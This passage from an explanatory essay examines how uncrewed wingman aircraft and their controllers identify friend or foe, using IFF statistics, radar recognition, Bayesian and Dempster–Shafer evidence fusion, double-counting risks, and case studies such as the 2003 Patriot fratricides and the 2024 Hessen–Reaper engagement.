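A reply is far more conclusive. In the original example, 855 friends reply and one hostile appears to, so about one in 856 contacts that appear to reply is hostile.

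If the same sky also holds 200 airliners, none of them can answer a Mode 5 question. That makes 344 contacts that don't answer, of which only 99, or 29%, are hostile. Most airliners will answer a civil question, so crews can use that to identify them. But a program that checked only Mode 5 couldn't tell the airliners from the enemy.

Asking again adds little evidence if whatever caused the first silence, such as a dead transponder, is still there. If failures were independent, a friend would stay silent twice only once in 400 times, and two silences would raise the probability of a hostile from 0.69 to about 0.98. Suppose instead that two-fifths of the silent friends had their antennas hidden by a turn and answer the second question, while the other 27 friends and all 99 silent hostiles stay silent. The probability then rises only to 99/126, or 0.79. An uncrewed wingman could repeat the question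 dozens of times in a few seconds, and a program that counted each silence as new evidence would soon calculate a probability close to 1 with little evidence to support it. Having a different aircraft ask from another angle would be more useful, because it would deal with a broken interrogator or a hidden antenna, though not with a missing key.

### The wingman as a contact

Other people also see an uncrewed wingman on their screens, and they may have to decide whether to shoot at it. The German navy faced that decision in February 2024 and nearly destroyed an American drone.

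The air-defense frigate Hessen had just joined Aspides, a European Union mission to protect merchant ships in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Its radar detected a drone, but the crew received no IFF reply. They asked nearby allies about it, failed to establish whose it was, and fired two SM-2 missiles. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper flying with its transponder off, according to Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*. Both missiles missed, and a US defense official said the Reaper was undamaged and continued its mission. (Accounts disagree on the day, with dates from February 24 to 27.)

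To the crew, the drone must have looked like a plausible threat, because the Houthis were attacking ships with drones and the Hessen was there to defend merchant ships against them. It was unclear whether this drone was dangerous, according to B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024). DW reported that the chief of the German navy, Vice Adm. Jan Christian Kaack, called the engagement "textbook". The crew does seem to have followed its procedure. It looked for a reply, asked its allies, and applied its rules of engagement.

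The weak point was that the crew may have learned little from asking its allies. DW describes the result as no response or a negative one. A reply of "not ours" from someone who knew the position of every allied drone would have been real evidence, but if nobody answered, the crew had only a second unanswered query.

The two silences may also have had a common cause. *"Hesse" on fire*, in the German naval magazine marineforum, describes the Reaper as unregistered as well as silent. The magazine's editors suggest that the drone may have been flying for another agency, so that the Americans who received the query didn't know about it, or that US ships were not sharing their full picture with Germany. This is informed speculation, but The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* confirms that the European mission operated outside the American-led mission's command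 and communications structure. If any of these explanations is right, the crew would have heard much the same from its allies whether the drone was American or Houthi, so asking them did very little to identify it.

None of the identification checks caught the mistake. The missiles missed because of a technical error in one of the Hessen's radar systems, according to a briefing to the German parliament that marineforum quotes. If the radar had worked, the ship would probably have destroyed an ally's aircraft while following its procedure.

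An uncrewed wingman could have the same problem. The parliamentary briefing says that the Hessen tried to call the drone and have it identify itself, but failed. A fighter pilot who hears such a call on the radio can answer it, check the transponder or turn away. A wingman has nobody aboard to do this, so the call has to reach its controller, who may be on a different frequency or busy with another aircraft.

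That person may also be the last to notice a transponder fault. A wingman reports its position to its controller over the control link, so the controller's display can show it as friendly whether or not its transponder works. If the transponder fails, every other crew in the area sees a fast jet that doesn't reply to interrogation, perhaps of a type they have never seen, possibly returning from the direction of the enemy. A simple precaution would be to have another aircraft interrogate each wingman after takeoff and again before it goes forward, and to show the controller the result.

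Mode 5 should help. NAVAIR says the Navy's transponder is meant for nearly every crewed and uncrewed platform of the Navy, the Army and the Coast Guard. If commanders keep a wingman's transponder in standby so that it transmits less, it could still reply to a lethal interrogation. But the shooter's equipment must be able to send one, and a transponder that is switched off, as the Reaper's was, won't reply.

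Wingmen that often fail to reply would also make silence weaker evidence that any contact is hostile. In the earlier invented example of 900 friends and 100 hostiles, suppose half the friends were wingmen that fail to reply 10% of the time, twice as often as crewed aircraft. The number of silent friends would rise from 45 to about 68, and the probability that a silent contact is hostile would fall from 0.69 to 0.59. Two-thirds of the silent friends would be wingmen, so a pilot who gets a request to fire at a silent contact may be looking at another pilot's drone.

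## Recognizing an aircraft that does not answer

An aircraft's type may still be recognizable from its radar returns, emissions or images when it does not reply. This is called noncooperative recognition. Every method compares a measurement with a library of known types, so the reliability of a match depends on the quality of both.

### What the sensors measure

Spinning blades leave a pattern in a radar echo. An aircraft's closing speed shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), and a blade moving toward or away from the radar adds its own shift. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) illustrates this with a helicopter whose four seven-meter blades turn four times a second. The blade tips move at about 176 meters per second, and the echo contains a steady line from the body with four evenly spaced waves around it. A computer can count and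 time the waves, then look for helicopters that match.

For a jet, the radar detects reflections from the blades at the front of the engine, which are compared with a library of blade counts and typical rotation speeds. The radar needs a line of sight into the intake, so the method works best from ahead and fails from the side or when a curved duct hides the engine. It also identifies only the engine, which different aircraft can share, as some F-15s and F-16s do.

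A high-resolution range profile shows how strongly each slice of the aircraft reflects radar waves, from the nearest part to the farthest. Each slice is *c*/(2*B*) thick, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the radar's bandwidth. With 400 megahertz of bandwidth, a slice is about 38 centimeters thick, and a 15-meter fighter seen from ahead covers about 40 of them. Software compares the peaks with stored profiles of known aircraft types.

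A profile adds together the echoes from all parts of the aircraft at the same distance from the radar, so it doesn't show the aircraft's width. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, point out that different targets can therefore produce similar profiles. The peaks also shift when the target turns, because the order of its parts by distance changes and some parts hide others. Fuel tanks and missiles under the wings change the profile too.

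Inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR) imaging recovers the aircraft's width. As an aircraft rotates relative to the radar, one wingtip approaches slightly faster than the other, and the radar uses the difference to place echoes across the aircraft as well as along it. A fighter flying straight at the radar barely rotates and gives a poor image, although that angle is good for reading its engine blades. A hard turn blurs the image. *Self-Supervised-ISAR-Net Enables Fast Sparse ISAR Imaging* (2025) notes that interference and the radar's other jobs can also leave gaps in the echo. Software can fill these gaps, but the filled parts of the image are estimates.

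If an aircraft is using its radar, a receiver can also measure the frequency, length and spacing of the pulses and compare them with a library of known radars. This can work at very long range, but only while the target transmits. It may not identify the type of aircraft, because several types may carry the same radar, and a modern radar can change its signals through software.

Infrared and optical sensors produce a picture to compare with stored images, and a person can check a picture much more easily than a range profile. Distance is the main difficulty. At 50 kilometers, a fifteen-meter fighter spans about a sixtieth of a degree, which is roughly the smallest detail a good eye can see, so the sensor needs a powerful telescope. Cloud can block the view altogether, and an aircraft seen from ahead shows only its narrow front.

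Speed, height and maneuvers are the easiest to measure. A computer compares them with what each type of aircraft can do and usually does. This comparison is better for ruling types out than for confirming one. A contact at twice the speed of sound isn't an airliner, but a fighter can easily fly like an airliner. Aircraft and missiles can also look alike for a while when both are descending.

An enemy can try to deceive any of these methods with jamming, decoys or imitated signals, so a close match doesn't prove that the measurement was genuine.

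### How well recognition software works

Recent research on range profiles reports high accuracy, mostly on simulated aircraft. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognize 12 simulated types through noise and jamming. It named the right type about 94% of the time, compared with 48% to 86% for older networks they retrained on the same data. When the noise and the jamming were each ten times as strong as the aircraft's echo, accuracy fell to about 76%. On real measurements it reached 96%, but with only three types to choose from.

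The test was fairly easy because Zhao and colleagues split one collection of profiles into training and test sets, so the network had already been trained on every type under similar conditions. Other projects use similar data. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) used 12 simulated types, including the F-15 and F-18, viewed from a sixty-degree range of directions, and real measurements of two Soviet-designed transports and a Cessna business jet. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) simulated the F-22 and the Russian Tu-160 bomber, but all its real measurements came from airliners.

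Air forces presumably have secret measurements of real fighters, so the public percentages are weak evidence that a wingman's software would do well or badly.

When Brient and colleagues gave their classifiers the angle from which the radar observed each target, accuracy rose by about 7% on average. In their more reliable set of ship data, a network given one profile was right 74% of the time without the angle and 79% with it. Networks given the angle and a series of profiles were right up to 91% of the time. The gains mostly remained when software estimated the angle from the ship's movement.

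Those tests used ships and ground vehicles, not aircraft. An aircraft mostly points where it is going, so a wingman could estimate the viewing angle from the aircraft's track, though the estimate would be worst during a hard turn. A second wingman off to one side could add a different profile, which would be a better check than a repeat measurement from the same place. But neither wingman would recognize an aircraft type missing from their shared library.

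### Types missing from the library

A basic classifier has no "none of these" output. It divides 100% probability among the types it was trained on, so an unfamiliar aircraft gets the label of the type it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. The unfamiliar aircraft could be a new enemy fighter, an ally's trainer or another pilot's wingman.

Open-set recognition lets a classifier output "unknown" when a target matches none of the types it was trained on. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies this to drones' radio signals. It defines the goal as identifying the known types correctly and putting everything else in one unknown class. Under criteria like those described earlier, a contact classified as "unknown" should remain a bogey.

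Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping three of their 12 types out of training. The network accepted 99.75% of the profiles from the nine familiar types as familiar. Its AUROC was 90.5%, which means that a randomly chosen familiar profile gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A pilot would want a different number, the share *u* of unfamiliar aircraft that the software passes off as a familiar type. Zhao and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures set a minimum. Every familiar profile that the network accepts outscores every unfamiliar one that it rejects, so

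AUROC ≥ 0.9975 × (1 − *u*).

If both figures come from the same score, an AUROC of 0.905 means that *u* is at least 0.09. So the network gave the wrong aircraft's name to at least one in eleven unfamiliar profiles, and the true share could be much higher.

The choice of threshold also matters. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on recognizing individual transmitters, distinguishes two error rates for unknown signals that pass as known. Researchers can set the threshold after the test, so that exactly 90% of the known test signals pass, or fix it beforehand using data from the original receiver. Only the threshold fixed beforehand resembles combat, where nobody can readjust the software after seeing the right answers.

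Adding a missing type to the library can also make the software worse at recognizing the other types. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) explains that a network that learns only from new samples tends to overwrite what it learned about older types. The paper's method reduces this loss in work on ship profiles. Engineers who add a new enemy fighter to a wingman's library during a war would still need to retest the software on the aircraft it already recognized.

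### Type and allegiance

The pilot may know exactly what type an aircraft is and still be unsure whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both fly Su-27s and MiG-29s. In 1991, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides, and both flew the French-built Mirage F1.

Suppose 40 aircraft of one type are in the air, 30 of them enemy and 10 friendly. Even if a recognizer always identifies the type correctly, a matching contact has only a 75% chance of being an enemy. Better radar or software can't raise that number, so the pilot needs other evidence, such as a track from an enemy airfield. A neutral neighboring country may fly the type too, so the recognizer could match its border patrol aircraft to an enemy fighter.

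An aircraft's type is much better evidence of its side when only one side flies that type. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15s in March 2026 while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. Iran has no F-15s, so reliably identifying the type should have been enough to stop those shots. US Central Command gave no cause at the time, and it isn't clear what the Kuwaiti crews thought they were shooting at.

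### The Tornado that matched a missile

The loss of the British Tornado ZG710 in 2003 began with a recognition error. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

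The symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them, and an IFF interrogation got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense. Both men in the Tornado died instantly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The computer had compared the aircraft's flight path and other characteristics with criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad and covered many different missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

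Lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so the unanswered interrogation added little evidence beyond the symbol itself. Neither a real missile nor a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would have answered. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concluded that the battery relied on a single source of identification, encrypted IFF, which failed.

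There were other things to check, at least in principle:

- **The air picture.** The other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, according to The Cove, and ZG710 was following the published return procedure. Knowing both would have made a friendly aircraft much more plausible. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio.
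- **Mode 1.** All coalition aircraft used this unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. It might not have saved the Tornado, though, because the likeliest fault was a power failure, which could have silenced Mode 1 too.
- **The flight path.** If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. If the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

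The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not Iraqi ones or false alarms. They followed their rules, and looking more carefully at the same screen probably would not have helped.

The Tornado's crew didn't know about the IFF problem either. They had checked the IFF switches, but some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft, ZG710, had answered any interrogation during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command afterward recommended a live IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after takeoff.

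US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The British explanation is more convincing. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, but some transponders will always fail, and the battery's software classified an aircraft with a failed transponder as an incoming missile.

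### The F/A-18C on April 2

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired, Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, led a study of the shootdowns. On April 2, with this arrangement in place, Patriot missiles killed Lt. Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18C.

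There are two accounts of what happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. A battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered two missiles fired.

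Hawley says the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference, not from a missile or the F/A-18C. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its seeker to look for the supposed ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

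These accounts place the error at different steps. Central Command says a real aircraft was misidentified. In Hawley's version, the system reported a target that did not exist, and the order to fire was unintentional. Hawley knew the system and the people well, but he was writing 14 years later, and the Post had only a summary of the official report. His account does explain how operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile, which the summary did not.

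Agreement between operators was poor evidence. If interference caused the false track, it may have affected several radars at once. If the operators were all tracking the F/A-18C, similar equipment and training may have led them to the same mistake. A second look was a sensible safeguard, but it needed independent evidence.

### Forty-one thousand flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the defense against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. The panel also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile system.

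It found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also worked largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

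The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. US Patriot units shot down two aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they made only 11 engagements, so those two aircraft were 18% of everything they fired at, as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) pointed out. The rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

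The Board wanted operators to have more control, which requires operators who can use it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow aircraft.

The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but wrote in 2017 that courses and unit training had not become substantially longer. He doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all, because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then know enough about the wider situation to overrule it within a minute.

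## Combining the evidence into one identity

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little beyond a symbol and an unanswered IFF query. An uncrewed wingman and the fighter controlling it will often have more, such as radar measurements, an infrared direction, a match in a library of emitters and reports from other aircraft. Software combines these into a fused track, a track built from several sensors or platforms. It assigns each measurement to an object, estimates how the object is moving, and combines the evidence about what the object is and whose it is.

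The best public account of how a fighter combines evidence into one identity is *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), written by engineers at Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer. The paper gives no error rates for identification. It cites a 20-to-1 kill ratio in a 2017 exercise, but stealth, tactics and pilot skill also affect that ratio, and it doesn't show how often the software got an identity wrong.

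### From measurements to a track

The software compares each new measurement with the predicted current position of every existing track and accepts a match if the gap is small relative to the expected error. If the prediction and the measurement are each typically off by 100 meters, the gap between them will typically be about 140 meters. Software that allows three times that gap will accept any measurement within about 420 meters of the prediction, so two fighters flying 300 meters apart can both match the same track.

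The sensors also have to be aligned with each other, which Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues call sensor registration in *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking*. A radar that points half a degree off misplaces a contact 100 kilometers away by almost 900 meters, enough to make one aircraft look like two. Lemons and colleagues describe duplicate tracks as one of the main difficulties in fusing data from other F-35s. Lockheed devoted the last few software versions of the jet's development phase to addressing the clutter on the display.

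A wrong match at this stage makes every later step unreliable. The software might combine one aircraft's missing IFF reply with its neighbor's engine signature, as if both belonged to the same aircraft.

To estimate motion, the software predicts the object's next position, then corrects the prediction toward each new measurement, with a larger correction when the measurement is more precise. If the prediction is accurate to 200 meters and the measurement to 100, the best estimate lies four-fifths of the way toward the measurement. The software also records the new estimate's expected accuracy and uses it to match the next measurement.

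Sensors differ in how many aircraft they detect and what they measure. Aviation Today (2018) reported an example that Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for fusion and a co-author of the F-35 paper, gave at a 2018 conference. With 35 aircraft nearby, the infrared sensor might detect all of them but give only their directions. The electronic warfare receivers might pick up 22, and the radar might have only six in view. Two jets that measure the direction to the same aircraft from different places can triangulate its position.

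The F-35's software then estimates each object's affiliation, class and aircraft type, with a confidence level for each estimate. About once a second it checks whether every track is accurate and complete enough, and directs the sensors to collect whatever is missing. In older fighters the pilot did much of this by hand, adjusting the radar's scan and tilt. An F-35 pilot has more time for tactics but makes fewer of the decisions about which contacts to examine further.

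### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine evidence about identity. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, given hostile) / P(evidence, given friend).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means an enemy is ten times as likely as a friend to produce the evidence. When there are several independent pieces of evidence, the software multiplies the odds by the ratio for each one.

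In the invented battle with 100 enemies and 900 friends, the odds that a random contact is hostile start at 1 to 9. Since 99% of enemies and 5% of friends don't reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 19.8. Multiplying the starting odds by that ratio gives the 2.2 to 1 found earlier.

The wingman now gets a reading of the contact's type. Suppose every enemy aircraft is type X, and one ally also flies it, so 5% of friends are type X. The recognizer reports "type X" for 90% of type X aircraft and for 0.5% of everything else. An enemy then produces the reading 90% of the time and a friend about 5% of the time, so the reading multiplies the odds that the contact is an enemy by about 18. Those odds rise to 39.6 to 1, leaving about 1 chance in 41 that the contact is a friend.

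Ninety percent of the misleading readings come from the ally's aircraft, which the recognizer identifies correctly. If the ally didn't fly type X, the same recognizer would have a ratio of 180.

Finally, a radar aircraft reports the contact as hostile. If such a report is ten times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, and is independent of the other evidence, the odds that the contact is an enemy rise to 396 to 1, leaving a 1 in 397 chance that it is a friend.

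### NATO's identification process

NATO has a standard for doing this kind of calculation, called the identification data combining process. Its number is STANAG 4162, a STANAG being a standardization agreement among NATO members. Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, built a prototype from a draft of the standard and ran it with simulated and live data in a German air-defense control center. Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes a later version by the manufacturer Airbus, which works as follows:

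1. The software attaches a source's reading to a track.
2. It looks up how often that source gives that reading for each kind of object the source can distinguish. An engineer has prepared this table in advance.
3. It translates the result into common categories, such as own, enemy and nonaligned forces. A second table gives, for example, the share of enemy aircraft that are type X.
4. It looks for contradictions between sources and alerts the operator if it finds any.
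5. It multiplies the results together, and then multiplies by the expected mix of forces in the area.
6. It proposes the label with the lowest expected loss.

The translation in step 3 uses a simple sum. If *D* is the reading, *O* the kind of object and *B* the side it belongs to, then

P(*D* | *B*) = Σ P(*D* | *O*) × P(*O* | *B*), added up over all kinds of object.

The ratio of 18 came from this sum. The recognizer's 90% and 0.5% belong in the engineer's table, and the shares of enemies and friends that fly type X belong in the second table. A radar test can check the recognizer's figures, but it can't detect a change in the shares, such as when an ally has just sent a squadron of type X to the war.

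Bodenmüller also allows different tables for good and poor matches between a reading and a track, which can change the result considerably. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the type reading came from an enemy flying close to the contact, a friendly contact would get a "type X" reading 13.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the ratio would fall from 18 to less than 7.

The last step turns probabilities into labels. The NATO labels include unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. A loss table assigns a number to how bad each label would be for each true identity. Suppose calling a friend hostile has a loss of 100, calling an enemy suspect has a loss of 1, and the other combinations of these two labels and identities have a loss of 0. "Hostile" then has the lower expected loss only if the odds that the target is an enemy rather than a friend are above 100 to 1. At 39.6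 to 1 the software proposes "suspect", and at 396 to 1 it proposes "hostile".

Commanders can prepare different loss tables for peace, tension and war. If the first loss fell from 100 to 30, a contact with odds of 39.6 to 1 would change from suspect to hostile without any new evidence.

The process keeps sensor performance, the mix of forces and the commander's view of the risks in separate tables, so a reviewer can find which figure was wrong. But someone has to supply all these figures, including some about the enemy. Stroscher and Schneider found that imprecise starting figures caused no problem when the sensors were well understood and contributed at least some information. That is encouraging for a contact with several good readings, but it can't be true of a contact known only by its silence, because the result then depends heavily on the share of enemies in the sky. They also warned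 that live data differs from what the specifications suggest, and that only intensive testing can tune the process.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

The main alternative to Bayesian probability lets evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among them. After an unanswered query, the support, called mass, might be 0.6 for "enemy" and 0.4 for "friend or enemy". The 0.4 is the part of the evidence that doesn't decide between the two, and it doesn't imply that they are equally likely. A Bayesian probability doesn't represent this part separately.

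Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses and giving each product to whatever the two sets have in common. It throws out the products that contradict each other, whose total is *K*, and scales up the rest:

*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) × *m*₂(*C*) / (1 − *K*), added up over all *B* and *C* whose overlap is *A*.

If two sources each assign 0.6 to "enemy" and 0.4 to the undecided "friend or enemy", combining them raises "enemy" to 0.84 and reduces "friend or enemy" to 0.16.

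Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources disagree. Suppose one classifier gives 99% to fighter and 1% to airliner, and another gives 99% to bomber and 1% to airliner. Airliner is the only possibility they share, so the rule gives it 100%. Multiplying the same figures as probabilities gives the same answer, so the error comes partly from classifiers that rule a possibility out completely. Yager's rule, a common fix, moves the contradictory part to "undecided", which would leave the pilot with 99.99% undecided.

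Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, look for an approach between these two. When their classifiers disagree, the software moves belief to a small set of similar types. When new evidence about the target's intent conflicts strongly with the old, the software stops combining them and starts over. The method named the right type out of eight in 88% of cases and the right intent, such as hostile or suspicious, in 93%. The researchers had to generate the data themselves because no public dataset exists. Their classifiers also all use the same measurements of the target's flight, so one bad track could lead several of them to agree on a wrong answer.

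Dempster–Shafer theory handles missing knowledge well, for instance when an aircraft type is new and nobody knows how often a recognizer will misread it, but its results are hard to interpret as probabilities. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, worked through a case in which Dempster's rule and ordinary probability gave different answers, and concluded that reading the results as probabilities is not appropriate in general. A mass of 0.84 on "enemy" therefore doesn't mean that 16 out of 100 such contacts will be friends.

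Software that needs a probability for a decision usually splits the undecided mass evenly among the possibilities. This would give "friend" and "enemy" equal shares of that mass even where friends outnumber enemies nine to one. The Bayesian method seems the better basis for deciding whether to fire because an air force can compare its probabilities with a count of actual errors. Recording how much of each probability rests on guesswork would still be useful.

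### Counting the same evidence twice

Both methods give wrong answers if the software counts the same evidence twice. In the running example, suppose the radar aircraft's crew called the contact hostile because the wingman had sent them its type reading. Once the wingman has read "type X", the crew will report "hostile" whether the contact is an enemy or one of the ally's jets. The report therefore has a ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 39.6 to 1 and the chance that the contact is a friend is still 1 in 41.

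Software that multiplied by 10 anyway would estimate that two or three of a thousand such contacts were friends, when about 25 would be. With the loss table above, it would also change the label from suspect to hostile. In the F-35's design, a track that already looks complete does not trigger a request for more sensor time, so inflated confidence could prevent the extra sensor measurements that might expose the mistake.

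A crew's report loses most of its value if they may have copied the wingman's reading. Suppose there is an even chance that the crew repeated the wingman's "hostile" reading or made their own check, which gives a "hostile" result for 80% of enemies and 8% of friends. They would then report "hostile" for 90% of enemies and 54% of friends. The ratio between these rates is 1.7, down from 10 for an independent check, so the odds that the target is hostile reach only 66 to 1.

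Reports can also overlap without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors. If *k* estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. However many arrive, they never reach 2.

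Dependence is hardest to notice when the evidence comes from different equipment. In the example, 45 friends don't reply to IFF and another 45 fly type X. If they are instead the same 45 aircraft, because the ally that flies type X hasn't yet converted to Mode 5, then 90% of silent friends produce the type X reading, the same rate as for enemies. The reading adds nothing, so the odds remain at 2.2 to 1, with almost one chance in three that the contact is a friend. The commanders of 1991 required two independent, physics-based identifications. An IFF interrogator and a radar use different physics, but their errors here aren't independent, because the ally's equipment causes both.

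### How designers try to prevent it

The simplest precaution is to share measurements instead of conclusions. According to Aviation Today, an F-35 uses information from other aircraft to build its own picture but sends them only what its own sensors have measured. Frey called secondhand information "rumors". The NATO process is similar. Stroscher and Schneider had stations exchange evidence before interpreting it as friendly or hostile, so that each station could apply the expected mix of forces once.

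If stations must send each other conclusions, the software can keep a record, called a pedigree, of the data behind each one. Liggins, Chong and colleagues introduced the information graph, which models how information flows through a network and helps trace what information two stations share. The software can then divide out the shared information, as *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains.

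Suppose the wingman has reached odds of 39.6 to 1. The mix of forces and the silence, which both aircraft have used, give 2.2 to 1, and the radar aircraft's independent check, with a ratio of 10, raises its odds to 22 to 1. Multiplying 39.6 by 22 gives 871 to 1, which counts the mix of forces and the silence twice. Dividing by the shared 2.2 gives the correct 396 to 1. If the radar aircraft had only the wingman's evidence, the calculation would be 39.6 × 39.6 / 39.6, and the odds would not change.

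Keeping such records is cumbersome in a large network, as *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) points out, so designers often use methods that are safe without them. The best-known method for positions is covariance intersection. If two estimates of a position are independent and each good to 100 meters, their average is good to about 70. If they might be copies of each other, covariance intersection keeps the accuracy at 100 meters. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) regard the case of completely unknown correlation as mature, but several cases of partly known correlation are still active research.

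When combining identity reports, a cautious program could count each source only once. This prevents copies from adding up but discards evidence if the reports were at least partly independent. Shao and colleagues calculated how much evidence is lost in a simple model where each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source carried as much evidence as 3 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 1 when the reports were exact copies. They also told language models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, two of the models followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability.

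Discarding evidence delays identification, as strict criteria do. But overconfidence in an identity seems the worse error when authorizing fire, because the pilot may never realize there was a reason to wait.

*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), on robots that work alongside people, takes a more direct approach and has designers specify which observations count as separate evidence. To do this, designers must know what the observations have in common. A pedigree can show that two readings came from different antennas on different aircraft, but not that both aircraft matched them against the same faulty library. The F-35's electronic warfare system, for example, identifies emitters with a data file loaded before flight. If four jets carry the same file and detect an enemy radar in an unfamiliar mode, they could all report the same wrong match, even though each jet shares only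 its own measurements.

Testing can reveal some of these hidden connections. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing a system's predicted errors with its actual errors, and treating a persistent gap as a sign that the designers overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a flaw in their sensor model. To test identification the same way, engineers could collect all the contacts that the software rated at 396 to 1 and count the friends among them. They would need several thousand such contacts for a reliable count, including allied aircraft with old transponders.

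The tests would probably need repeating for each kind of aircraft. Mitchell and Schuck (2024), both at Lockheed Martin, write in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that every practical fusion engine needs tuning to a particular application. An uncrewed wingman with cheaper sensors than an F-35 can't use the F-35's settings unchanged.

The F-35's software has also changed since 2018. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that its Project Overwatch had flown an AI model that put an "independent Combat ID" on the pilot's display. The model distinguished between emitters that the jet might otherwise have confused. Lockheed paid for the work itself and released few details, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026).

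A separate identification may not be independent evidence. If the model and the jet's existing software use the same receivers, a distorted signal could mislead both. If engineers trained the model on labels from the existing library, it may have learned that library's mistakes. After the flight, Lockheed's engineers trained the model to recognize a new emitter within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Such fast updates would be very useful against an enemy who changes a radar's signals during a war, but they could spread a wrong label just as quickly.

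### What the symbol leaves out

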